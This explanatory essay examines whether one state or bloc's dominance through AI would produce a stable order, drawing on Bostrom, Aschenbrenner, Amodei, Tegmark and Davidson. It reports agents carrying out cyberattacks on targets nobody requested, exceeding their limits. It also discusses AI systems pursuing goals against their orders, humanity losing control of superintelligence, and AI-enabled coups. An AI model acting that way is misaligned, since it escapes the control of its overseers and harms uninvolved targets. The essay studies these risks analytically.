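# Would global dominance by one state or bloc through AI produce a stable order?

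## What dominance, order and equilibrium mean here

Global dominance through artificial intelligence (AI) is a hypothetical outcome in which one state or bloc builds advanced AI well ahead of everyone else and uses that lead to gain lasting control of world affairs. Some strategists expect peace to follow, because the dominant power would have no rival of comparable strength left to fight. Critics expect revolts, coups, or a tyranny that nobody can remove. No state holds such dominance today, so every claim about how a dominant power would behave is conditional on one emerging.

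The *dominant power* is the state or bloc that controls world affairs in this scenario. A *bloc* is a group of states that act together under common rules, such as NATO or the European Union.

### From advanced AI to a singleton

*Artificial general intelligence* (AGI) is AI that can do essentially all cognitive work at least as well as a human. A government that had it could add as many AI scientists, engineers, analysts and officials as its computers could run. *Superintelligence* is AI far more capable than the best humans in nearly every cognitive field. In *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Bostrom (2017) defined it as an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest, so a program that only plays chess doesn't qualify, however well it plays.

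Bostrom also introduced the term *decisive strategic advantage* for a lead large enough to allow complete world domination. The United States alone had the atomic bomb from 1945 to 1949, but the political scientist Monteiro observed in *Unrest Assured* (2011) that the Soviet Union's superiority in conventional forces on the Eurasian landmass balanced American power. On that reading, even a nuclear monopoly did not give the United States a decisive strategic advantage.

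A *singleton* is a world order with one decision-making agency at the highest level. Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, wrote that this agency could prevent any internal or external threat to its own existence and supremacy, and could effectively control the major features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory. The concept is deliberately abstract, and covers a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship, a sufficiently powerful machine, or a moral code that everybody found it in their interest to follow and enforce. A singleton can contain great variety, as a liberal state does. Bostrom grouped these arrangements together because all of them could solve global coordination problems, such as arms races, that a world of independent states fails to solve. He added that if a singleton goes bad, a whole civilization goes bad.

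*Superintelligence* argues that the first superintelligence might obtain a decisive strategic advantage and would then be in a position to form a singleton. In that argument, the machine itself gains the advantage. Applying it to a government requires assuming also that the government keeps control of its own AI and that it chooses to act. A state could have the means of conquest and not use them, or use them and find that territory is harder to keep than to take.

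### Unipolarity, hegemony, empire and world government

In 1995 the United States was a unipole but not a singleton. *Unipolarity* is a distribution of power in which one state is far stronger than any other but does not govern the rest. *Unipolarity, State Behavior, and Systemic Consequences* (Ikenberry, Mastanduno and Wohlforth 2009) defines a pole as a state that commands an especially large share of the resources states use to achieve their ends and excels in every component of capability, including population, territory, military might and organizational competence. By the 1990s only the United States met that standard. According to the paper, in 2006 it accounted for 27.5 percent of world output and 46 percent of world military spending, while spending only about 4 percent of its own output on its military.

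The United States of 1995, though, had neither of Bostrom's two powers. Russia had enough nuclear weapons to destroy it, and Washington could not tax Indonesians or move the border between France and Germany. Monteiro listed eight other nuclear states, from Russia and China to North Korea, each of which had the means to deter any attacker, including the United States.

*Hegemony* is leadership by one state that sets and enforces the main rules while other states remain formally independent. Ikenberry and colleagues distinguished it from unipolarity because hegemony is a political relationship and unipolarity is a matter of resources, which don't guarantee that a state gets its way. Scholars disagree about how much control hegemony requires. Monteiro reserved the word for a state that can control the external behavior of all the others, which the United States has never been able to do. Under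 the looser definition above, American leadership of NATO counts as hegemony within the alliance.

An *empire* denies its subjects separate statehood. Monteiro quoted the political scientist Robert Jervis's point that unipolarity implies many legally equal nation-states, whereas an empire removes that equality. Rome ruled its provinces this way for centuries but never became a singleton, because it could not remove the rival empire in Persia on its eastern border.

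The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *World Government* (2006) describes *world government* as the idea of all humankind united under one common political authority. A strong world government would be a singleton, but a machine enforcing a few background rules could also be a singleton without being a government. A world government too weak to enforce its laws would not be a singleton. Kant feared that laws lose their force as a government extends its range, so that a universal monarchy would end in anarchy.

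### Three senses of "stable order"

Scholars of international relations have used "stability" to mean different things, sometimes changing their own definitions. Monteiro, who gave up on the word, traced its changing meaning through the work of Kenneth Waltz, a leading theorist of the balance of power. In 1964 Waltz defined a system's stability by its durability and by how peacefully it adjusts. He dropped peacefulness from the definition in 1979, and in 1993 he called combining the two a mistake. In *The Stability of a Unipolar World* (1999), Wohlforth included peace in the definition again and argued that American unipolarity was both durable and peaceful, two claims that need separate evidence.

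*Durability* is how long an arrangement is likely to last. *Peace* covers relations among states and life inside them. *Acceptance* is people's willingness to live under an order without being forced. History has examples of each without the other two.

The western Roman Empire lasted about five centuries after Augustus. It had acquired its subjects mostly by conquest, and Judaea rose against it in 66 and again in 132. Rivals and bodyguards killed emperors so often that *Power laws in the Roman Empire* (2020) could apply survival analysis, a set of methods from clinical research, to the time before an emperor's violent death. By contrast, Czechoslovakia had two decades with no war and little political bloodshed after the Soviet-led invasion of August 1968, but few citizens would have picked its government, which fell within weeks in late 1989. In the autumn of 1956, Hungary had only acceptance.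 Imre Nagy's government won wide public support during an armed uprising, but Soviet tanks removed it in less than two weeks.

A unipolar world has only one great power, so it can have no war between great powers, but it can still lack peace. Monteiro counted the United States at war in thirteen of the twenty-two years after 1989, always against weaker opponents. If a dominant power governed everyone, the same killing might be recorded as policing, and the number of wars between states would fall to zero even if the violence continued.

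Acceptance is the sense that political scientists most often leave aside. Ikenberry and colleagues said that calling a system unipolar leaves open whether it is coercive or consensual, legitimate or illegitimate. Acceptance matters because an order can last and keep the peace but still be dreadful. Kant called universal despotism "the graveyard of freedom". People may also gain from an order's collapse. Resilience's *States have a shelf life of about 200 years* (2024), a commentary on research into the lifespans of pre-modern states, notes that in some cases the majority grew more prosperous after their state fell. But acceptance is only a rough guide to whether an order is good, because a regime can manufacture it. Bostrom listed mind control among the technologies that could keep a singleton in place.

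### The challenge test

An order is in *equilibrium* when no actor able to upset it expects to gain by trying. For any one actor this comes down to a comparison. Let *p* be the chance that a challenge succeeds, *G* the gain if it does, *C* the cost of trying, and *K* what the actor gets by complying. The actor challenges the regime if

*p* × *G* − *C* > *K*

or, rearranged, if *p* is greater than (*C* + *K*) / *G*. Suppose that independence is worth 100 to some country, that a revolt would cost it 20, and that submission brings it benefits worth 10. It revolts only if it puts its chances above 30 percent. Now suppose the dominant power grows greedy, so that submission costs the country 10 instead of paying 10. The threshold drops to 10 percent.

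A dominant power thus has four ways to keep an actor in line. It can lower the chance of success with surveillance and better weapons, punish attempts more harshly, shrink the prize, or reward compliance. Only the last makes the regime more pleasant to live under, so an equilibrium can hold for a very long time without acceptance. Wohlforth's explanation of why no state balanced against the United States (armed or formed alliances to check it) fits the formula closely. In the passage Monteiro quotes, Wohlforth argues that no other major power could hope to win a war or a long rivalry (a low *p*), and that weaker states had reason to side with the strongest one while the expected costs of balancing remained prohibitive (a high *C*).

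The reasoning is much older than unipolarity. In 1713 the Abbé de Saint-Pierre proposed a federation of Europe's princes whose members would all take up arms, at shared expense, against any member that broke the treaty. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Rousseau granted that if this federation existed for a single day it would last forever, because every member would learn from experience where its own interest lay. He also thought that only a revolution could establish it, and that it might do more harm in a moment than it would prevent for ages. Similarly, an arrangement may pass the test for equilibrium once everyone has joined it and still be ruinous to reach.

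Actors can only guess at *p*, and some wars start because somebody guessed wrong. The chance of success also depends on what others do. A lone protester has almost no chance, but a million together may have a good one, so a regime can pass the test against each citizen acting alone and still fail it against a crowd. *Political science meets physical science*, which draws on work by Steven Levitsky and Lucan Way, attributes the long lives of revolutionary autocracies to united elites and an atomized society. Where no faction breaks away and citizens cannot count on one another, defiance does not spread.

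Five actors could challenge a dominant power, and a stable order has to pass the test with all of them:

- Outside states, which can arm, form alliances, sabotage or strike.
- Populations, at home and abroad, which can revolt, strike or simply stop cooperating.
- Insiders, meaning the officials, officers and company heads who run the machinery of control. Their prize is unusually large, because a successful coup delivers the dominance itself, intact.
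- Allied governments, if the dominant power is a bloc. They can leave it or combine to push a partner out.
- The AI systems that do the regime's work. The test applies to them to the extent that they pursue objectives of their own that conflict with their orders. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, the claim that intelligence and final goals can vary independently, is a reason not to assume that a more capable system will be a more loyal one.

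### Durability as a yearly chance of collapse

A regime that passes the test this year may fail it later, when a leader dies, a weapon spreads or an enemy miscalculates. Durability can therefore be measured as a yearly chance of collapse. If that chance is *h* and never changes, the probability of lasting *n* years is (1 − *h*)ⁿ. A regime with a 1 percent yearly chance of collapse has about a 37 percent chance of lasting a century, and lowering the yearly chance to 0.1 percent gives it about the same chance of lasting a millennium.

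| Yearly chance of collapse | Median lifetime | Chance of lasting a century | Chance of lasting a millennium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69 years | 37% | 0.004% |
| 0.45% | 154 years | 64% | 1% |
| 0.1% | 693 years | 90% | 37% |

The middle row of the table roughly matches the historical record for empires. Arbesman (2011), in *The Life-Spans of Empires*, examined empires across more than three millennia and found that their lifetimes fit a "memoryless" distribution, in which a 300-year-old empire is no more likely to fall in the next year than a 30-year-old one. Discover's *The fall of empires as an exponential distribution* gives the average lifetime in his data as 220 years, which implies a risk of about 0.45 percent a year. *Quantifying the 'end of history' through a Bayesian Markov-chain approach* (2022) reports simulations of forms of government, in which a full autocracy lasted a median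 of about 69 years before becoming a democracy, and a full democracy had a median lifetime of about 244 years. The median for autocracies matches the top row of the table, but the average does not. A constant risk of 1 percent a year would give an average of 100 years, and the simulated average was about 84, so the risk in the simulation was not quite constant.

A study of 324 pre-modern states by Marten Scheffer and colleagues goes against the constant rate more directly. The memoryless finding was based on 42 empires. According to Washington State University's *Aging societies more vulnerable to collapse*, the risk of termination rose steeply over roughly the first two centuries and then leveled off. "Termination" in the data ranges from a new ruling elite to the loss of government, written records and much of the population. Any estimate for a dominant power would have the same ambiguity,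 since a palace coup can end a regime without ending the dominance.

In *A Generalized Gompertz Law for the Rise and Fall of Empires*, Roman, Jayakumar and Wiesner (2026) offer a reason why an empire's age might affect its survival. They model its territory *x* as changing at the rate *rx*(1 − *e*^(*αt*)), where *r* is the pace of expansion, *t* is time counted from the peak, and *α* is the rate at which the burden of administration and coordination grows. The empire expands until the peak. After that, the burden outweighs the gains, and the empire loses a growing share of its remaining territory each year. They fit this curve to fourteen empires. For Britain, the burden grows at about 7 percent a year, and they note that the Colonial Service grew at a comparable rate, from about 1,000 officers around 1900 to nearly 18,000 posts in 1954.

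The fit is less impressive than it sounds. All fourteen empires had already shrunk, so the sample could not include any that had kept their territory. Roman and colleagues also smoothed out abrupt drops as probable quirks of record-keeping. One of these was Portugal's loss of 90 percent of its area between 1820 and 1822, even though Brazil did declare independence in 1822. Their curve describes territory and provides little direct evidence about the odds of survival in a given year. The evidence as a whole supports a yearly risk between a few tenths of a percent and 1 percent, probably lower for young states, and it comes entirely from regimes that had human officials and foreign rivals.

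Bostrom's suggestion that a singleton might be "perpetually stable" amounts to a claim that its yearly chance of collapse could fall towards zero, even if it started higher. A regime with a 1 percent chance of collapse in its first year, and half the previous year's chance in every year after, would have about a 98 percent chance of never collapsing. This is a numerical example of *lock-in*, a point after which important features of the future become very unlikely to change.

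Risks from separate sources add up, which makes it hard for a regime to last very long. If each of the five actors independently posed a 0.2 percent risk of collapse a year, the total risk would be about 1 percent a year, and the regime would more likely than not collapse within a century. For the regime to have a 37 percent chance of lasting a millennium, the risk from each actor would have to average about 0.02 percent a year.

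## The case for a dominant state or alliance

The best-known proposals for dominance through AI deal mostly with how to win it, and far less with how the winner would keep its yearly risk of collapse low. Two of them come from people who have worked at American AI companies, and both treat China as a rival that could win instead.

### Win first, then offer terms

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, set out the blunter plan in *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays from 2024. He called AGI by 2027 "strikingly plausible". If AI then began to improve itself rapidly, a lead of months could be the difference between a roughly human-level system and a substantially superhuman one. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) quotes his claim that the military advantage would be decisive even against nuclear deterrents. He expected better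 sensors and targeting to improve missile defense, and robot factories to build thousands of interceptors for each opposing missile.

Under Aschenbrenner's plan, the United States races until it is clearly going to win decisively, and then offers China and its other adversaries a deal. They accept a regime of non-proliferation and safety norms, and in return the United States promises not to interfere in their affairs and shares the peaceful benefits of superintelligence. Aschenbrenner expected them to accept because they would know they could not win. He also wanted to avoid a standoff in which a desperate rival tries to sabotage Western projects by force, though he promised only "a semblance of stability" as the result. In terms of the challenge test, American superiority lowers a rival's chance of success (*p*), and the shared benefits raise what it gets by complying (*K*).

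The offer's promise of non-interference is worth little because the state making it will soon be able to break it without consequence. Political scientists call this a *commitment problem*: a bargain fails because one side cannot credibly promise to keep it once strong enough to break it. Beijing would have to judge the deal by what Washington might want ten years later, when China could no longer refuse its demands.

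Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, proposed a coalition of democracies instead of a single state. In his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), the coalition would secure its supply chain, scale up AI quickly, and block or delay its adversaries' access to chips and chipmaking equipment. It would use military superiority to put pressure on its adversaries, and it would offer more and more countries a share in the benefits of powerful AI in exchange for their support in promoting democracy. Amodei compared this offer to Atoms for Peace, the American program of the 1950s that shared civilian nuclear technology. As the coalition grew, its worst adversaries would become isolated, until they were better off giving up the competition and accepting the same bargain.

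Amodei and the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, call this strategy the "entente". The physicist Tegmark (2024) writes in *The Hopium Wars* that others privately call it "hegemony" or "crush China". Amodei hoped that it might lead to an "eternal 1991", a world in which democracies keep the upper hand and Francis Fukuyama's dreams come true. Fukuyama had argued, as the Cold War ended, that liberal democracy had no serious ideological competitor left. But 1991 falls near the start of two decades in which, by Monteiro's count, the United States was at war more often than not. An order modelled on that period could last and still involve violence at its edges.

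The two plans also offer rivals different things. Aschenbrenner would let the Chinese Communist Party go on governing China. Amodei's coalition exists partly to spread democracy, and the party would have much less reason to accept his bargain if it expected to lose power as a result.

### What a single agency could solve

Bostrom gave a more general reason to want a singleton, and it has nothing to do with China. In 2005 he listed four problems that many independent powers might be unable to solve:

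- Arms races, which are costly even when no war comes of them and could end in extinction.
- A race to colonize space. A model by the economist Robin Hanson predicts that, without a singleton, competing colonizers would burn up the resources they were competing for.
- Extreme inequality, for instance if one state or small group gains a decisive technological advantage and uses it to harm everyone else or to take enormous amounts of resources.
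- Evolutionary competition that rewards ways of life nobody would want. A singleton could change what the competition rewards.

The list supports national dominance less than it seems to. A dominant power would end the arms race only by winning it, so the world would first have to live through the dangers of the race. The third item also describes what a race produces, a single state with a decisive lead. Bostrom himself wrote that such a winner might form a singleton, but that a singleton created beforehand could have shared the benefits more equally.

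Bostrom warned that creating a singleton by force could be damaging and risky if opponents still had significant power, but that trying to prevent one could be too. Support might instead build gradually, perhaps after a catastrophe, much as the League of Nations and the United Nations grew out of the two world wars. He thought it more likely than not that a singleton would form eventually, but he didn't say that it would be a good one.

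### The argument in five premises

Neither Aschenbrenner's plan nor Amodei's comes as a formal argument, but both depend on roughly the same chain of claims:

1. A lead in AI becomes decisive, because it grows and brings military superiority with it.
2. The leader keeps control of its own AI.
3. The leader can stop its rivals from catching up.
4. The leader stays internally united and, if it is an alliance, the members stay together.
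5. Order follows.

The argument requires all five premises to hold, so it is less likely to be right than any one of them. Someone who gives each premise an 80 percent chance if the earlier ones hold should give the whole argument about 33 percent. With 90 percent for each premise, the total is still only about 59 percent.

| Premise | Aschenbrenner | Amodei's entente | Bostrom |
|---|---|---|---|
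| 1. Decisive lead | States it: months could be enough | Hopes for it: a temporary lead may become durable | Calls it one plausible route to a singleton |
| 2. Control of the AI | Expects it | Expects it | Does not need it, since the AI itself could be the singleton |
| 3. Rivals stay behind | States it: a non-proliferation deal | States it: chip controls, then isolation | States it: superior technology holds others back |
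| 4. Unity | Assumes it in the offer to rivals | Assumes it in the plan for the coalition | Makes it depend on surveillance and other security technology |
| 5. Order | States it, as a "semblance of stability" | States it, as the optimistic outcome | Leaves it open |

The fourth premise gets the least support. Amadori and colleagues doubt that the winner of an AI race, especially a democracy, could maintain its internal stability, because whoever controls a superintelligence could ignore courts, voters and legislatures, or stage a coup. Amodei has come to share some of this worry. In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he warned that AI's power and speed of progress create "a perfect storm for a surprise seizure of power". His examples include a fully automated drone army that obeys unlawful orders trained soldiers might refuse, and a surveillance system that infers the innermost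 details of every citizen's life from widely available data. He wants democracies to strengthen their legal protections in advance, which means the leading democracies still have to secure their unity.

Winning gives a state the means to impose order, but the fifth premise also requires the winner to choose non-interference and shared benefits. Aschenbrenner and Amodei assume that the winners will be democracies and will remain so. Without that assumption, the first four premises are equally consistent with a world tyranny.

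Amadori and colleagues sort expert opinion into three doctrines that differ mainly over the first two premises. Under the *dominance doctrine*, the first actor to build sufficiently advanced AI gains overwhelming power over all others and can then stop every other AI program by threat or attack. People who hold this doctrine accept the first three premises. People who hold the *extinction doctrine* expect AI to become just as powerful, just as fast, but reject the second premise. In their view, humanity will lose control of superintelligence and will probably go extinct or be permanently disempowered, so it hardly matters which government wins.

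Adherents of the *replacement doctrine* reject the first premise. They expect AI to take over much of the work people do, and some of them fear mass manipulation and extreme concentrations of power. But they don't expect it to produce military technology that lets one state prevail over all the rest. They see AI as a very important industry in a world that still has several great powers. The doctrines overlap, and many experts hedge between them. Amodei, for example, plans for a democratic victory but also warns about losing control of the technology meant to achieve it.

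### Tegmark's suicide race

Tegmark, who leads a research group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, disputed the entente's second premise. He argued that if the West adopts the strategy, China almost certainly will too, and both sides will cut corners on safety in order to win. The winner of an ordinary arms race ends up better off than the loser, but Tegmark called the race to AGI a *suicide race*, in which both sides lose massively if either builds it. His reason is that he thinks people are closer to building AGI than to working out how to control it.

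One reason he gave is that most of the work companies call alignment trains language models not to *say* bad things, which is different from making them not *want* bad things. He compared it to training a committed Nazi never to reveal his views. Another is that the first AGI will probably be a hybrid that joins a language model to long-term memory, databases and other software, and research on controlling such hybrids is extremely primitive. A third is that leading companies spend much less on control than on capability.

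Tegmark challenged anyone who disagreed to publish a plan for controlling AI. He did not accept that a company might be keeping a good plan secret for commercial reasons, since a company that loses the race is still better off if the winner can control its AI. He pointed out that Amodei and Aschenbrenner agree that smarter-than-human AI could take over, and merely predict that they will not lose control. He himself predicted an "eternal 1984" with a non-human Big Brother.

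Tegmark's alternative is *tool AI*, which he defined as controllable AI that helps people accomplish specific goals. Each country would allow any tool that met its safety standards and would keep AGI off the market until someone could give a quantitative guarantee that it was safe. Regulators already ask for such figures for jet engines (a failure rate below 0.0001 percent an hour) and nuclear reactors (a meltdown risk below 0.0001 percent a year). Tegmark expected governments to adopt these standards out of self-interest, as they did with drugs and aircraft. The United States and China could then harmonize their rules and together coerce the rest of the world into following them. He argued that this would make both countries richer by a much larger factor than either could achieve by raising its share of world dominance to 100 percent.

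This replaces one dominant power with two, and they would still have to stop everyone else from building AGI. So Tegmark rejects the second premise but keeps a version of the third.

One argument for dominance is that a wide lead gives a country time to be cautious. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a paper on competition between the United States and China, argues that a neck-and-neck race pushes developers to release models without prudent safety measures and makes governments reluctant to regulate. A country that is two years ahead can devote one of them to safety and still be ahead. If it stopped altogether while its rival continued, it would eventually fall behind and gain nothing.

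A simple model shows where the two sides part. Suppose a government values dominance with its AI under control at 100, a world in which both sides hold back at 60, and life under a rival's dominance at 20. Losing control of AI is worth 0 to everybody. Let *c* be the chance that a country building AGI without competition keeps control of it, and let competition multiply that chance by *r*, a number below 1. If both race, each has an even chance of winning. The government can then expect:

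| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Government holds back | 60 | 20*c* |
| Government races | 100*c* | 60*rc* |

Take Tegmark's view that control is unlikely and set *c* at 0.3, with *r* at 0.5. Against a rival that holds back, holding back is worth 60 and racing only 30, so mutual restraint is an equilibrium. But against a rival that races, holding back is worth 6 and racing is worth 9. Tegmark is right that both sides lose by racing, and his critics are right that stopping alone is worse still. (That second result holds for any value of *c*, provided competition does not cut the chance of control by more than two-thirds.)

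If control is fairly easy and *c* is 0.9, each government does better by racing, whatever its rival does. Racing scores 90 against 60 for holding back if the rival holds back, and 27 against 18 if the rival races. Both governments would still prefer mutual restraint to a mutual race, but no agreement holds unless each side can check on the other and punish cheating. The dispute therefore depends heavily on *c*, which nobody knows, and a single government that thinks it is high can end restraint for everyone. The model also leaves out a third option, sabotaging the leader.

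### The case in 2026

The official American position is close to the simplest form of the first premise. *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026) reports that President Trump said "whoever wins AI wins".

Anthropic made a more guarded version of the argument in May 2026. It argued that the United States and its allies could lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028 if they closed the loopholes that give Chinese laboratories access to American technology. These include smuggled chips, rented data centers abroad, and *distillation attacks*, in which a laboratory uses fraudulent accounts to collect a model's outputs and train its own model on them. In the hopeful scenario, the lead deters aggression and attracts partners. Those partners enlarge the market for American AI and add support for the coalition's rules, which extends the lead further.

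The company also warned against the word "race" because it falsely suggests a finish line after which one side has conclusively won. It expects an ongoing contest for advantage. That drops the strong form of the first premise. What remains looks more like hegemony than a singleton, because the democracies write the rules but China stays independent. Such an order would need constant upkeep. Anthropic named domestic political stability as one of the competition's four fronts but then set it aside, so the fourth premise is again undefended. The paper's third recommendation is to promote exports of American AI, which Anthropic sells. The newsletter ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition* accuses the company of unfounded confidence and an unwillingness to consider contrary evidence.

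Estimates of the present gap suggest that the lower end of the company's range is within reach and the upper end much less so. According to ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, Chinese developers are about six to seven months behind and would be about 13 to 14 months behind if they could not follow American laboratories so closely. They benefit from distillation, published research, stolen secrets and efficiency gains that American companies have already proved. The third premise requires the leader to stop its rival from benefiting in these ways.

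In September 2026 Amodei changed the emphasis of his case. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called for companies to slow the rate at which they improve their models. One reason was that AI had begun to help build its successors, a process known as *recursive self-improvement*. The other was an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents carried out cyberattacks on targets that nobody had asked them to attack, including the AI company Hugging Face. He wrote that similar but less severe incidents had happened across the industry, including at Anthropic. He proposed three steps:

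- Independent evaluators with employee-like access inside every leading AI company, to which Anthropic committed itself at once.
- Common safety standards, and limits on the rate of unchecked progress, among companies in democratic countries.
- Coordination with authoritarian governments, as far as this is possible and the democracies can verify compliance.

Amodei thought that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. This concedes much of Tegmark's objection, because it means developers can no longer expect control of AI to come in the course of building it. They need time to achieve control, and the lead gives them that time.

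The concession also weakens the first premise. A small lead was supposed to become decisive because AI would speed up the building of better AI. Amodei now writes that the industry should pursue this process "very carefully, if at all". In a second essay, he proposes a legal speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement (reviewed by the blogger Mowshowitz, 2026, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*). A leader that obeys the limit is safer, but it also gives up the main way it was expected to extend its lead.

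He still wants the United States and its allies to stay ahead. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports his view that no slowdown should let Beijing overtake them, and his support for keeping advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China. Slowing down and keeping the lead may be compatible. ChinaTalk concludes that a slowdown would shrink the US lead but probably not eliminate it, partly because Chinese developers would have fewer new American models to learn from. A voluntary agreement with China would be harder. Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic is sounding the alarm on the next generation of AI* quotes Anthropic's admission that training runs are far easier to conceal than missile silos, and that whoever continues while others pause could take the lead.

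The *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, described Amodei's proposal as an attempt to "uphold Washington's monopolistic hegemony in cutting-edge technology", as quoted by Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. *Anthropic CEO's China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation* (2026), a letter in *The Straits Times*, complains that one can hardly expect China to negotiate after calling it a "grave danger".

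The American and Chinese governments announced a dialogue on AI in September 2026. But the legal scholar Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that China will not accept a pacing deal that puts it permanently in second place. He wants the United States to be prepared to use threats to encourage a mutual deal. If he is right about China, Aschenbrenner's and Amodei's plans may well fail at the last step, which requires the rival to agree to come second.

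Some supporters of an American lead have much more modest aims. Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, want to extend the lead to buy time for managing risks and to gain leverage in negotiations. Their case doesn't require a decisive victory or promise a new world order, so most of the objections to the five premises don't apply to it. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, similarly accepts that democracies need enough strength to deter aggression, but he asks how a marginal advantage in models becomes military domination when manufacturing, energy, minerals and logistics also matter. If AI does become powerful enough to outweigh all of those, he sees no reason to assume that the United States will still control it.

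Aschenbrenner, Amodei and Anthropic do not make the same case for the European Union or NATO. Aschenbrenner's victor is the United States, and Amodei's coalition is open to democracies in general. Anthropic's allies are mainly the countries that make the chips, and it names Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and the Netherlands. Only the Netherlands belongs to either organization. Dutch chipmaking equipment gives the European Union leverage over the supply chain, but all the leading laboratories in Anthropic's hopeful scenario are American. An alliance on those terms would depend on the United States for the technology that made the alliance dominant.

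The Toda Peace Institute's *The limits of a coalition of democracies* rejects any ruling coalition. It recommends that a body with legitimacy beyond any one alliance have the power to certify and restrict the most dangerous AI systems, with the United Nations working alongside regional organizations. This proposal is closer to Bostrom's singleton by consent than to either American plan, and it would require the leading states to hand over their advantage before using it.

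## How a lead in AI might become lasting dominance

The case for dominance depends on a lead in AI becoming decisive. A country might achieve this economically, by growing until every other economy is negligible beside its own, or militarily, by gaining capabilities that no rival can counter. The economic route requires no aggression but leaves rivals with their nuclear weapons, which the military route has to make useless.

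### Outgrowing the rest of the world

Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), by Tom Davidson, asks whether the leading country in AI could gain a decisive strategic advantage through growth alone, without breaking any international norm. Davidson calls the piece speculative, and he leaves out the possibility that other countries would intervene by force. He makes one argument about the speed of growth and another about unclaimed resources, mainly in space.

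In recent history, economies have grown roughly exponentially, doubling about every 30 years. If two economies grow exponentially at the same rate, their relative size never changes, so one that is eight times as large as the other today will still be eight times as large in a century.

AGI could change this by letting a country use its output to create more labor. A rich country can already build more factories, but it can't produce the workers to staff them. With AGI and capable robots, it could spend part of its output on more AI labor, which would produce more output. Some of that labor would do research that makes the rest more productive, so growth would speed up as the economy got larger. Davidson acknowledges that most economists don't expect AGI to accelerate growth significantly.

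A simple equation for accelerating growth is

d*Y*/d*t* = *aY*^(1+*b*)

where *Y* is output, *a* sets the pace, and *b* measures how strongly an economy's size feeds back into its growth. If *b* is zero, the growth rate is always *a*, which is ordinary exponential growth. If *b* is above zero, bigger economies grow faster, and output becomes infinite at a finite date *T*, the blow-up date. No real economy becomes infinite, so the equation must stop applying some time before then.

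Davidson's charts use the case *b* = 1, where the solution is *Y* = 1/(*a*(*T* − *t*)), so output is inversely proportional to the time left until *T*. A follower one year behind on the same path always has one more year left, so when the leader has *s* years left, its output is (*s* + 1)/*s* times the follower's.

| Time left before the leader's blow-up date | Leader's size relative to a follower one year behind |
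|---|---|
| 10 years | 1.1 times |
| 1 year | 2 times |
| 0.1 year | 11 times |
| 0.01 year | 101 times |

If both economies instead doubled every 30 years, a one-year head start would keep the leader about 2 percent larger forever. A difference in starting size has the same effect as a head start. If one country begins twice as large as another and both follow the equation with *b* = 1, the smaller one will have only doubled its output when the larger one reaches its blow-up date.

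In practice, limits end this accelerating growth well before that date, and the result depends on whether they restrict the speed of growth or its final size. Suppose factories and robots can't copy themselves faster than a certain rate. Once both countries reach that rate, they grow exponentially again, and the ratio between them stops rising. The leader then stays ahead by the number of doublings that fit into its lead time.

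| Fastest possible doubling time | Final advantage from a six-month lead | Final advantage from a one-year lead |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1.4 times | 2 times |
| 3 months | 4 times | 16 times |
| 1 month | 64 times | 4,096 times |

Davidson estimates that physical capital would double about once a year soon after AGI, though he finds it plausible that the shortest achievable doubling time is a matter of weeks. If output doubles every year, a country with a one-year lead would have an economy twice the size of its rival's, which is about the gap that might exist between the United States and China without AI. If output doubles every month, the leading country would produce more than 99.9 percent of the two countries' combined output.

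ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese developers are about six to seven months behind, which would correspond to an advantage of roughly 1.5 times in the slowest case and 64 to 128 times in the fastest. But this estimate covers only AI models, not the whole economy. China has the larger manufacturing base, and Davidson thinks it could produce more than half of world output if it leads on AI, especially if superintelligence requires a massive industrial build-up.

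A limit on how large an economy can grow would eventually erase a lead. If technology stops improving and the leader runs out of resources, it stops growing and the follower catches up. Davidson's second argument is that the leader might prevent this by claiming resources in space. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth. If a country has 90 percent of world output when it becomes possible to harness the rest, and it claims 90 percent of the solar system's resources, its lead becomes permanent.

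Space could also enlarge the lead if the first country to arrive can take nearly everything. A country with 60 percent of world output might then end up with more than 90 percent of the resources. Davidson leaves open whether the first to arrive could take that much. Other countries would have a strong reason to stop the leader unless it could credibly promise to respect their sovereignty. Such a promise faces the same commitment problem as Aschenbrenner's offer to China.

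### Trade and imitation

The growth calculation treats each country as a closed economy. When countries trade freely, they grow as a unit, so the largest trading bloc pulls ahead. If the United States, which produces about a quarter of world output, stopped trading while everyone else continued, the rest of the world would outgrow it. In the equation with *b* = 1, American output would have grown by only 50% when the rest of the world reached its blow-up date.

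A country that wants to outgrow everyone therefore needs more than half of world output before it cuts them off. Davidson finds this plausible for the United States. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and he estimates that a similar increase would take the United States to about 70 percent. (The United States produces about a quarter of world output, or one-third as much as the rest of the world. If it grew eightfold relative to the rest, it would produce 73 percent.) The United States and its allies together already produce more than half.

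Even a country with 70 percent of world output could not make everything it needs. To do so, it would have to rediscover, for example, what the Dutch company ASML knows about chipmaking machines. Davidson imagines a sudden break in trade that cuts every country's output to a third. He thinks a leader might accept this, because an economy that doubles every year would recover in about 19 months. The leader could also separate gradually, or threaten to separate to get terms of trade that preserve its lead.

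Davidson takes more seriously the objection that rivals could copy the leader's technology. Japan and China grew much faster than the United States for decades because they could adopt technologies that others had already developed. AI has spread in similar ways. OpenAI's announcement of o1, a model that improves its answers by computing for longer, was itself enough to make such systems much easier to reproduce. Rivals can also use distillation, which means training a model on another model's outputs, and they can buy a robot or a phone and take it apart to learn how it works.

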